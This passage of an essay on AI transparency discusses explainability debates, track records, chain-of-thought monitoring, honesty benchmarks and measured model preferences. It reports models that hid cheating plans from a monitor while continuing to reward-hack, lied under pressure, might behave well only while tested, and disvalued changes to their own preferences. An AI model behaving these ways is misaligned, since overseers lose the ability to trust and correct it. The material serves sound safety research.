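A list of three rules is fully transparent, even in the demanding sense that people can explain every mechanism. Where the stakes are high, people should insist on full explanation when it means giving up this little, but that doesn't show they should insist on it when it means giving up a lot. Rudin allows that some high-stakes tasks may need a black box, though she hadn't encountered such a task in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Writing software is probably one now, since no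 interpretable model does it nearly as well as a large language model.

The ethicist Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). As Buijsman explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), London starts from the fact that medicine often lacks a theory of why diseases develop and why treatments work. Less accurate tools leave some diseases undiagnosed and put patients through unnecessary tests. Doctors have a duty to prevent these harms, so London concludes that they shouldn't put explainability ahead of accuracy where nobody understands the underlying causes.

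Medical history gives him some support. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a sign that a patient might die suddenly. The explanation was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

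Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to, and neither argument requires full transparency regardless of the drawbacks. Rudin's advice works best when an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, while London's applies when it is less accurate. How often each case occurs is an empirical question, and according to Buijsman, studies have found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate.

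### Accurate tools and bad decisions

Buijsman agrees with London that results matter, but points out that an accurate tool doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Others could change their answer after seeing one from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's.

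People can also rely on a tool too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters given a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

Explanations don't always reduce over-reliance. In several studies, telling people which inputs had mattered most made little difference to their decisions. Buijsman replies that these explanations didn't help people predict the system either, so they probably hadn't produced any understanding. Explanations designed to make answers easy to check did reduce over-reliance.

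He suggests changing the tool's role. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. At one health insurer, an AI system approves the strongest claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. An employee can then explain every refusal even though nobody can explain the AI system, and that explanation is all that someone contesting a refusal, like the loan applicant, needs.

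Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that understanding how a medical model works can be useful, even though people can test whether it is accurate and fair without that knowledge. They imagine a doctor who learns that a model recommended a treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. In another case, she might find that the model had made a mistake. Lim and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer transparent models, but think greater accuracy could outweigh it.

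### What makes a record good evidence

Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe computational reliabilism, which Durán helped develop and which applies this view to computers. On this view, researchers can judge an algorithm from three kinds of evidence: its technical performance, how well it draws on established science, and how its results hold up when other scientists test and debate them.

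Accuracy alone isn't enough to justify relying on an AI system. Two researchers reported about 95% accuracy for a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. Scientists have good reason to think that faces don't reveal criminality, so a reliabilist can reject the network whatever its accuracy.

Durán and Pozzi also raise an objection to transparency. If people use one program to explain another, they need a reason to trust the explaining program, and using a third program to explain that one only postpones the problem. This is a good reason not to take explanations on faith, but people can often test an explanation directly, as Cammarata did when he predicted which new images would activate a neuron. Reliabilists also have to end their chain of checks at some point, since somebody must decide whether the validation tests were any good.

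Reliabilism has trouble with rare but very serious failures. Suppose tool A makes a mistake in 2% of cases, and each mistake costs £1,000. Tool B makes a mistake in only 1% of cases, but one in ten of its mistakes costs £100,000 and the others cost £1,000. The average cost per case is

$$\text{A: } 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = £20 \qquad \text{B: } 0.009 \times 1{,}000 + 0.001 \times 100{,}000 = £109$$

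So B is right more often but costs over five times as much. A record therefore has to show how bad the mistakes are as well as how often they happen.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the boldest claim for testing. He thinks that trusting an AI system means expecting it to fulfil a "contract", which specifies what it should do and on what kinds of input. If $C$ is the contract and $E$ is the evidence about the system's behaviour, its trustworthiness is

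$$P(\text{the system fulfils } C \mid E)$$

Shen argues that interpretability isn't necessary for trust, because people who can run a system on any input can measure how well it fulfils the contract. He adds that interpretability isn't sufficient for complex systems either. Programmers who have read a long program still test it, and he quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

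The first half of the argument is convincing when people can state the contract precisely and test the system on the inputs it will receive. Shen concedes that testing may take enormous effort, and that without such inputs people have to infer how the system will behave. Interpretability can then greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

### People as the standard of comparison

Judges and hiring committees are opaque too, and Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is a double standard. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, gives the example of a committee that tells a job applicant her references were unconvincing. The applicant doesn't expect the committee to explain what happened in its members' brains. Explanations of human decisions usually mention beliefs and goals, so a consistent standard would require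 explanations of machine decisions at a similar level.

This standard may be hard to apply, because many philosophers deny that current algorithms have beliefs and goals. Vaassen offers another, based on people's need to know what affects important decisions about them so that they can plan their lives. They need this whether a person or a machine makes the decision. An applicant who knows that her references were the problem can get better ones, but telling her that she was rejected because she applied would not help her, even though it is true.

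Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard for some kinds of decision, including some in automated transport. There are good reasons to want more evidence about a machine than about a person. People have similar minds, so they can often guess how a colleague will behave in a new situation, but they probably would not have guessed that Tesla's driving software would mistake the full moon for an orange traffic light. A fault in one model can also affect millions of decisions, whereas different judges tend to make different mistakes.

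Ross (2022) thinks in *AI and the expert* that experts are a better comparison for AI than ordinary people. Patients can't follow all of a surgeon's reasoning, but they can reasonably rely on it, especially when a lot is at stake. Ross would allow opaque AI in important matters if no transparent process could do the job as well, people couldn't explain the model in the time available, and the benefits justified the risk.

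Patients trust surgeons partly because medical boards license them and can strike them off, and because independent experts often reach the same conclusion. Ross suggests that AI developers could similarly train several models with different designs on different data and see whether they agree. She admits that AI has a short track record, and suggests measuring it in epochs, or complete passes through the training data, instead of in years. This doesn't help much, because a model doesn't face new situations when it goes through the same data again.

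A surgeon's reasoning is opaque to her patients, but other surgeons can question it and notice when it is bad. Nobody can yet check a whole large language model this way. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they learned from much the same text, because they may share blind spots.

### From a diagnostic tool to an agent

Most arguments for relying on a track record assume that AI, like aspirin, can't behave well during a trial in order to win approval. Shen makes this assumption explicit by treating AI as a deterministic tool with no moral agency, which always gives the same output for the same input.

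But a deterministic agent can still be unsafe. A test is rarely identical to a real opportunity to do harm, and an agent could respond to small differences between them. It might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, while always giving the same output for the same input. Diagnostic tools can also fail in new conditions. Shen mentions medical models whose developers wrongly expected success at one hospital to carry over to another. But a diagnostic tool's failures don't depend on whether anyone would catch them, whereas an agent's might.

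Suppose a bank's AI agent has made 10,000 payments, none of them over £10,000, and has never stolen anything. It may be honest, or it may be waiting for a chance to steal £1 million at once. Both kinds of agent would have the same record, so the bank can't use it to tell which kind it has, and another million small payments wouldn't help. The record does show that the agent isn't a petty thief. To distinguish an honest agent from one that is waiting, the bank would have to give it realistic chances to steal large sums, or learn something about what it wants.

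Understanding is most valuable here because it can help people predict what an agent will do in situations that nobody has tested. Employers choosing a finance director care about a candidate's motives as well as her record, since the job will give her powers she has never had. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have it. The bank doesn't have to settle that question, but it does need to know whether the agent's aims would lead it to steal when it got the chance. That requires more than a record of small payments but much less than an explanation of every mechanism.

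### Giving people too much to read

One drawback of demanding complete disclosure as a precaution is that it can make people worse at noticing mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model.

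In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly divided into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and they saw either its full formula or only its predictions. All four groups saw the same predictions. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

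People who saw the formula with two inputs were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they weren't significantly more likely to follow its advice when it was good. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted them. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that these apartments were unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

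The participants weren't experts, and the longest formula had only eight inputs. A full account of a language model would be far longer. The experiments are therefore evidence against giving people everything at once while they are making a decision, but not against giving them more of what they need, because the warning about unusual apartments was itself extra information. A specialist with months to study a model could also use details that would overwhelm someone with only a minute.

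### Cheats, thieves and private data

People who know exactly how a test works can prepare for it. Regulators published the procedures they used to test car emissions, and Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the test conditions and turned up the emission controls. On the road, some cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer who knew every question in a safety test could likewise train a model to pass it without making the model safer.

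Changing one's behaviour in response to a rule can be legitimate. A borrower who learns that late payments count against her and starts paying on time is doing what the lender wants, and she is exercising the kind of control over her life that Vaassen wants to protect. The problem arises when people can improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Exam boards deal with this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. AI regulators could similarly publish their standards but not every test. The Volkswagen case also supports more transparency of another kind, because regulators would have caught the company sooner if they could have inspected its software.

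Disclosure can also expose private information. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data just by prompting it. Some of the passages contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Publishing all the training data would expose far more of this information.

A model's weights can be dangerous if misused. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used the published weights of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to remove most of its safety training for less than $200. This is a strong reason not to publish a dangerous model's weights, but a weak reason to withhold them from an inspector who can keep them secure.

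Some secrecy mainly protects profits. Rudin points out that a company would struggle to charge for a model with three simple rules. Companies need some reward for their work, but when a court uses a model to decide whether somebody goes free, lost profits are a poor reason to keep the rules from the defendant.

### Training against the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought sometimes reveals misconduct that is hard to detect from its actions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2025, describes using one model to read another's chain of thought while the second learned to solve programming tasks. The first model caught the second planning to cheat, for instance by getting its code past the tests without solving the problem.

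The researchers then tried penalising the model for writing about cheating. With enough of this training, it stopped mentioning its plans but often went on cheating. Hubinger had described this fear in his example of the gold coins. The researchers advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought.

Developers may also do this by accident. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori and colleagues found that a chain of thought can become less informative even when training penalises only the final answer. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published later in 2025, was more encouraging. It found no large loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the scale OpenAI was then using. Neither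 result is certain to hold for later models, which developers may train in other ways.

Overseers can read as much of a model's chain of thought as they like without making it less informative, but developers can make it less informative by rewarding the model for what it writes there. Publishing the chain of thought may be riskier than showing it to overseers, because a company whose customers can read it will want to make it presentable. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the full chain of thought from users. It gave commercial reasons, but it also said that it wanted to use the chain of thought to monitor the model, and so didn't want to train it to fit company policy or users' preferences.

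### Trust and expertise

The philosopher Onora O'Neill noticed a similar problem with people. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she observed that institutions had become much more open but the public hadn't come to trust them more. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Transparency reduces secrecy, but people can still publish misleading documents or release more information than the public can sort through. Openness can even encourage evasion, as when employers write bland references because they know the applicant will read them.

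O'Neill wanted people to be able to check and question what others told them. A company could meet that standard better by publishing ten claims about a model that outsiders can test than by publishing 10,000 pages that they can't. Her argument is a reason not to measure honesty by the quantity of disclosure, but it doesn't support a company that wants to avoid scrutiny.

C. Thi Nguyen goes further in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), arguing that experts often have good reasons that only other experts can understand. Experts who have to justify themselves to the public may invent reasons that the public will accept, or stop acting on the reasons they can't explain. For example, an experienced nurse might be able to tell that a patient is getting worse before any of his measurements change. If her hospital requires a measurement to justify every call to a doctor, she can make up an excuse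 or wait until the patient is worse. Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency, because it also exposes bias and corruption, but he thinks people should admit that it can damage expertise.

Of these drawbacks, the one Nguyen describes counts most directly against more transparency, because even a modest demand for public reasons could make the nurse worse at her job. This depends a lot on the audience, though, since she could probably explain herself to another experienced nurse. The equivalent in AI would be a model that performs worse because its developers have restricted it to reasoning that people can follow.

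At high stakes, that may be a price worth paying. Suppose an opaque agent would gain a company £100 million if it is sound and lose it £1 billion if it isn't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. A more understandable agent would gain only £80 million, but its overseers could catch more of its faults before using it, which would reduce the chance of the same loss to 5%. In millions of pounds, the expected results are

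$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = -10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95 \times 80 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 26$$

The company should choose the less capable agent, even though its overseers still wouldn't understand everything about it.

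## What it is to disclose an AI system's beliefs and values

A company that wants a more understandable agent has to decide what it needs to understand. Whether the bank's payments agent would steal £1 million, for example, depends on what it wants and what it believes it could get away with. Wants and beliefs are the standard examples of propositional attitudes, and Chalmers adds others, such as intending, supposing, hoping and fearing. Some attitudes come in degrees. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.25 in rain. Utility is the counterpart for wanting. It measures how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another and has no obvious absolute scale.

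An attitude consists of a stance and a proposition, and an overseer has to get both right. Suppose an inspection tool shows that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system. Chalmers points out that the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even an overseer who knew which wouldn't know whether the system wanted it, expected it or was supposing it to work out what would follow. A program that plans flood defences has to consider people drowning in order to prevent it. A lender's model might believe that banks often refuse loans to members of some group, or have that as a goal.

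### The thought log

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log". A second system would take in the computational facts about an AI system, such as its weights and activations, and produce a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, part of the log might look like this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement (credence 0.8) | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
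| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

Someone watching the board would see only the move in the log's last line. The log also records why the program made that move and how confident it was.

Chalmers describes two extensions to a simple log of an AI system's attitudes. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and mechanism logging would record which parts of the network produced it. If a lending agent judges an applicant to be a bad risk, a simple log would contain the same entry whether the agent had relied on her missed payments or her surname. Reason logging would show which one the agent relied on, and mechanism logging would help an engineer correct the agent if it had relied on the surname.

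The idea is older than language models. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), which Chalmers treats as the ancestor of his project, the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about his mind. He asked how to work out from those physical facts what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. Lewis also suggested a format for the answers. Each entry would give something Karl believes or desires, expressed in a sentence of his language or ours, along with its degree and time.

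Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who allowed an interpreter to use only behaviour as evidence. Behaviour often fits several combinations of belief and desire. If a firm's agent pays a supplier late, it may want to treat the supplier fairly and believe that the invoice is due next week, or it may know that the invoice is overdue and want to hurt the supplier. The interpreter has to work out the belief and the desire together, and facts about the agent's internal workings could help.

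Lewis didn't regard his problem as a real-life task, since nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, but Chalmers acknowledges that they have no complete theory of how to derive its attitudes from those facts. Most existing theories rely on what usually causes an internal state, what the state causes, or both. If a state occurs whenever an agent reads about overdue invoices, and strengthening it makes the agent pay at once, the state probably represents that an invoice is overdue.

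### Why no log can be complete

An agent that believes an invoice is due on Friday arguably also has a standing belief that the invoice is due on Friday or it is snowing in Cairo, even if it has never thought about the weather there. Chalmers argues that whoever believes $p$ also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Since there are infinitely many propositions $q$, no tool, however good, could produce a complete list of an agent's beliefs.

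Even ordinary beliefs can be endlessly many, though a critic might deny that anyone believes all these odd combinations. An agent that can compare numbers believes that 1,001 is more than 1,000, that 1,002 is more than 1,001, and so on.

Omitting such trivial consequences does no harm, because anyone who knows that the agent believes $p$ can infer "$p$ or $q$" without examining the agent again. By Blackwell's test, the shorter log is therefore as good as the endless one for every decision. But Chalmers suggests three ways of shortening the log that would omit more than trivial consequences, and those omissions could matter a great deal.

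One option is to log only the attitudes that are active at the time. While the bank's agent pays an electricity bill, a standing aim to steal £1 million at the first opportunity may play no part in its processing, so its log could look innocent for months. Another option is to log the most significant attitudes, which requires a scale of significance. The dormant aim would rank near the bottom of a scale that measures influence on the current payment, but at the top of one that measures how much an attitude should affect the bank's decision to trust the agent. The remaining option is to search for attitudes that meet some criterion, such as every goal that involves moving money to the agent's own account. This could uncover dormant attitudes, but only of the kinds that somebody thought to search for.

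So even the most ambitious proposal for disclosing a system's attitudes would disclose them only in part. Its designers have to decide what to leave out, and to do that well they need to know what decision the log is meant to inform.

A log may also need facts from outside the system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where a different substance looks and behaves exactly like water. A person there could be internally just like someone on Earth, but her word "water" would refer to the other substance. Similarly, if a bank tests its agent on a simulated copy of the payment system, "I have moved £1 million" could describe a harmless exercise in the simulation and a theft in the real system, with the same activations in both. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment, or describing the content more cautiously, for example as "the clear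 liquid around here" instead of "water".

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Logging an AI system's beliefs requires a way to recognise them. Economists can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose one and paying her a dollar if it happens. This doesn't work well with a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look inside the model and propose four standards for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

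The first is accuracy. On settled questions the model should be able to answer, the states should mostly match the facts, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. But on any list of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and their accuracy was high. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

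Coherence requires a model that believes Paris is in France to disbelieve that it isn't, and to keep the same belief when the sentence is reworded. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model won't be confident of both. Coherence alone isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

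Uniformity means the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects. If a method researchers have checked on cities and arithmetic works everywhere, overseers can use it on questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, since models seem to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements, even when both are about cities.

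The last standard is use, which requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers could alter the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that belief.

### A counterpart for values

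An overseer also needs to know what a system wants, and three of these standards for belief carry over fairly easily to preferences. First, a system's preferences should be coherent. Among other things, if it prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it should prefer $x$ to $z$. If it preferred $z$ to $x$ instead, someone could charge it £1 to swap $z$ for $y$, £1 to swap $y$ for $x$ and £1 to swap $x$ back for $z$, leaving it with what it started with and £3 poorer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) lists such exploitation among the security risks of unstable preferences. Second, preferences should be uniform, so that a system that cares about patients' lives in a quiz also cares about them when it schedules operations. Third, the system should use its preferences in deciding what to do.

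*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) turns some requirements of this kind into measurements. It treats the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers as choice probabilities and checks whether they behave like stable preferences. For example, a model that is indifferent between options A and B should give each label half the probability. If it gives the first label 80%, it is probably responding to the order of the options.

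Accuracy has no direct counterpart for desires, because a desire can't be true or false. The nearest substitute is that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers considers something like this part of what it means to believe and desire. But an action has many effects, and a system may want only one of them. An agent that pays suppliers late might be trying to save the firm interest or to please a manager who likes a large bank balance. Overseers could tell the agent that late payment no longer saves any interest. If it believes them and starts paying on time, it was probably trying to save interest.

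Overseers also have to distinguish a system's values from the values its developer publishes for it and the values it professes, both of which are easier to obtain. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. These documents help overseers recognise when a model departs from what the company intended, but training may not have produced the intended values. A delivery firm's agent might have a published rule of honesty and say that it values honesty, yet tell customers that their parcels are on the way when they are still in the warehouse. If training taught the agent to repeat the rule, its own statement adds little to the published one.

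### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for the kind of gap between belief and statement that the delivery agent shows. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers give a model a reason to misstate the answer, for example by asking it to write for a client who would prefer a different figure. They also ask it about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions.

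Let $S$ be what the model says under pressure, $B$ what it says when asked neutrally and $T$ the truth. The benchmark scores two things separately:

$$\text{accurate if } B = T \qquad\qquad \text{lying if } S \ne B$$

A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. If a model answers inconsistently when asked neutrally, the researchers record that it has no belief and don't count it as lying. They don't count evasive answers as lies either.

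Of the ten models whose lying rates Ren and colleagues list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Newer models have since replaced all ten. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). So a company can't infer from a model's improved accuracy that it is becoming more honest.

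Another language model did the scoring. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time, so the one-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 means little. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time, which is some evidence that it was doing more than misremembering facts.

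For an overseer, the test's main weakness is that Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as what it consistently says when it has no apparent reason to lie. If a model told the same lie in both settings, $S$ would equal $B$ and the test would record it as honest. One of the test's six kinds of scenario doesn't elicit beliefs. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt in those cases gives the model the facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. The test also counts only false statements, so an agent that deleted a customer's files and didn't mention it would pass. The test covers coherence and accuracy fairly well, but doesn't establish whether the neutral answers guide anything else the model does.

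### Inferring values from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models value by making them choose. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models to pick the better of two, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistency, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

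$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. The largest had cyclic preferences (preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$) less than 1% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed substantially. The researchers don't take this to show that present models resist changes, but an overseer who may need to retrain a model would want to know about it.

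Their most striking results are exchange rates. They found that the utility of $N$ units of some good $X$, such as lives saved in a particular country, closely followed $a_X \ln N + b_X$. If two goods have the same $a$, then $N_1$ units of the first are worth as much as $N_2$ units of the second when

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, although it may deny this when asked directly. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

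These ratios are sensitive to small errors. If $a$ is 1, a ratio of ten to one corresponds to a difference of 2.3 between the two values of $b$. Utilities run from about −3 to 3, and a change of wording that raised the difference by 0.7 would double the ratio to twenty to one.

To check whether wording affected their results, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasings and different labels, and after long stretches of unrelated software logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with one another.

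Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they gave five leading models 180 survey questions about values, and changed only the order of the answers and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. They also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues don't replicate when a model can answer that it is indifferent.

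Later studies, using other questions, also found instability. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), researchers asked models how much money would make up for an inconvenience to the user. Asking in a language other than English nearly always raised the price, sometimes by up to a hundredfold. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. For periods of one to five years, several model families made the same choice less than half the time when the options changed places.

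These results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which stops a bias towards the first option from distorting the ranking but also hides how strong the bias is. A model that always chose $x$ when it came first, and 20% of the time when it came second, would appear to have a mild 60% preference for $x$. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes can also stay high while a few utilities move far enough to change the exchange rate between them tenfold. There is therefore much better evidence that large models reliably rank an asteroid strike below a kayak than that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life.

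The option to be indifferent is harder to interpret. Critics can say that forcing a choice creates preferences the model doesn't have, just as someone who has to choose between two identical tins of soup will take one of them. Defenders can reply that a model trained to treat nationalities equally will say it is indifferent whether or not it is, so offering the option means measuring professed values again. Both sides rely on questionnaire answers, so to settle the matter, researchers need to find out whether the preferences influence anything besides those answers.

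### Whether the preferences do any work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test. They fitted utilities for seven newer models and used them to predict 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models again had coherent preferences. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each.

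If the models had worked harder for what they preferred, the judges should have favoured the work done for high-ranking outcomes. Over 8,400 pairs of prompts, they favoured it 51.2% of the time, with a margin of error that includes 50%. The models were able to do better, since the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort, and 61.2% of the time when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled".

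The models may not have taken the sponsor seriously. A person might also prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it. But when success would fund something harmful, of a kind that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, their work beat work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So an aversion to harmful projects seems to affect what these models do, while their ranking of countries or religions doesn't, at least in these tasks. The models may, however, have been reacting to alarming words in the prompt rather than to what the money would do.

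Some evidence points the other way. Ren and colleagues measured how much models valued honesty by having them choose among outcomes such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models that gave honest outcomes higher utility lied less in the pressure tests, and the correlation was at least moderate (−0.52 on the weaker of two ways of counting). Training could have produced both the choices and the honest behavior without one causing the other, but the choices would still have helped an overseer predict which models lied more.

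*AI Revealed Preferences* connects choice and conduct more directly, because its twenty models, from ten providers, had to perform the tasks they chose. All twenty had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks. These preferences concern what to work on and do not show what a model would do with access to a bank's money.

For now, a list of a model's fitted utilities shows how the model answers a certain kind of question, and is not a disclosure of its values. Overseers should give an entry more weight if it stays the same when the wording and order change, and much more if it also predicts what the model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences.

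### Whether there is anything to disclose

Some people would object that AI systems have no beliefs or values to disclose, perhaps because they think such attitudes require consciousness, understanding or a mind, which these systems lack. Chalmers replies that interpreters can use a less demanding notion of these attitudes. A thermostat has no mind, but it has a state that represents the room as being at 60 degrees and a goal of bringing it to 70. Models of the world and goals in this sense may be enough to explain and predict what a system does. If the bank's agent has a goal of stealing, the bank will lose the money whether or not the agent is conscious.

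The thinner notion is so easy to satisfy that, with enough imagination, someone could say a river has the goal of reaching the sea, so it needs standards like those of Herrmann and Levinstein. They concede that language models may have no states that meet these standards, and think that describing the models as having beliefs wouldn't be very useful in that case.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject a narrower objection, that truth is irrelevant to a language model because it only predicts the next word. They answer that this confuses what a process selects for with how the result works. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps. A network may likewise predict text better if it represents what is true.

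Other critics say that overseers don't need to attribute attitudes to a system, since its weights and input determine everything it will do. Chalmers accepts that predicting its behavior from these may be possible in principle, but points out that people might not be able to follow the prediction, and that it would miss general patterns. For example, someone who knows that a chess program wants to win can expect it to respond to a threat to its king in positions she has never seen, without calculating any activations.

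Finally, models often give different answers to the same question. Chalmers thinks this isn't enough to show that they believe nothing, because people are unreliable too, and models answer many questions consistently. Where a model's answer depends on how somebody asks, he suggests that it has no stable belief on that question, or only one relative to the context. A disclosure can include this. For example, if a sales agent's choice between telling a customer the truth and closing a sale depends on which comes first in its instructions, the agent has no settled value to report, and the company that runs it needs to know that.

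## How well present methods reveal beliefs and values

Overseers who want to know what a model believes and wants can read its written reasoning, ask it, read its activations, or give it to investigators who combine these methods. To test a method, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, so they plant something in a prompt or train a model to misbehave. A method that detects a fraction $d$ of faulty cases and raises a false alarm in a fraction $f$ of sound ones has two likelihood ratios:

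$$\text{clean result: } \frac{1-f}{1-d} \text{ in favour of soundness} \qquad \text{alarm: } \frac{d}{f} \text{ in favour of a fault}$$

A method's alarms are conclusive if it never raises a false one, but it may still miss most faults. Many tests also measure how well a method detects dishonesty in a single response, which is easier than detecting that a model has a lasting harmful aim.

### Reading the chain of thought

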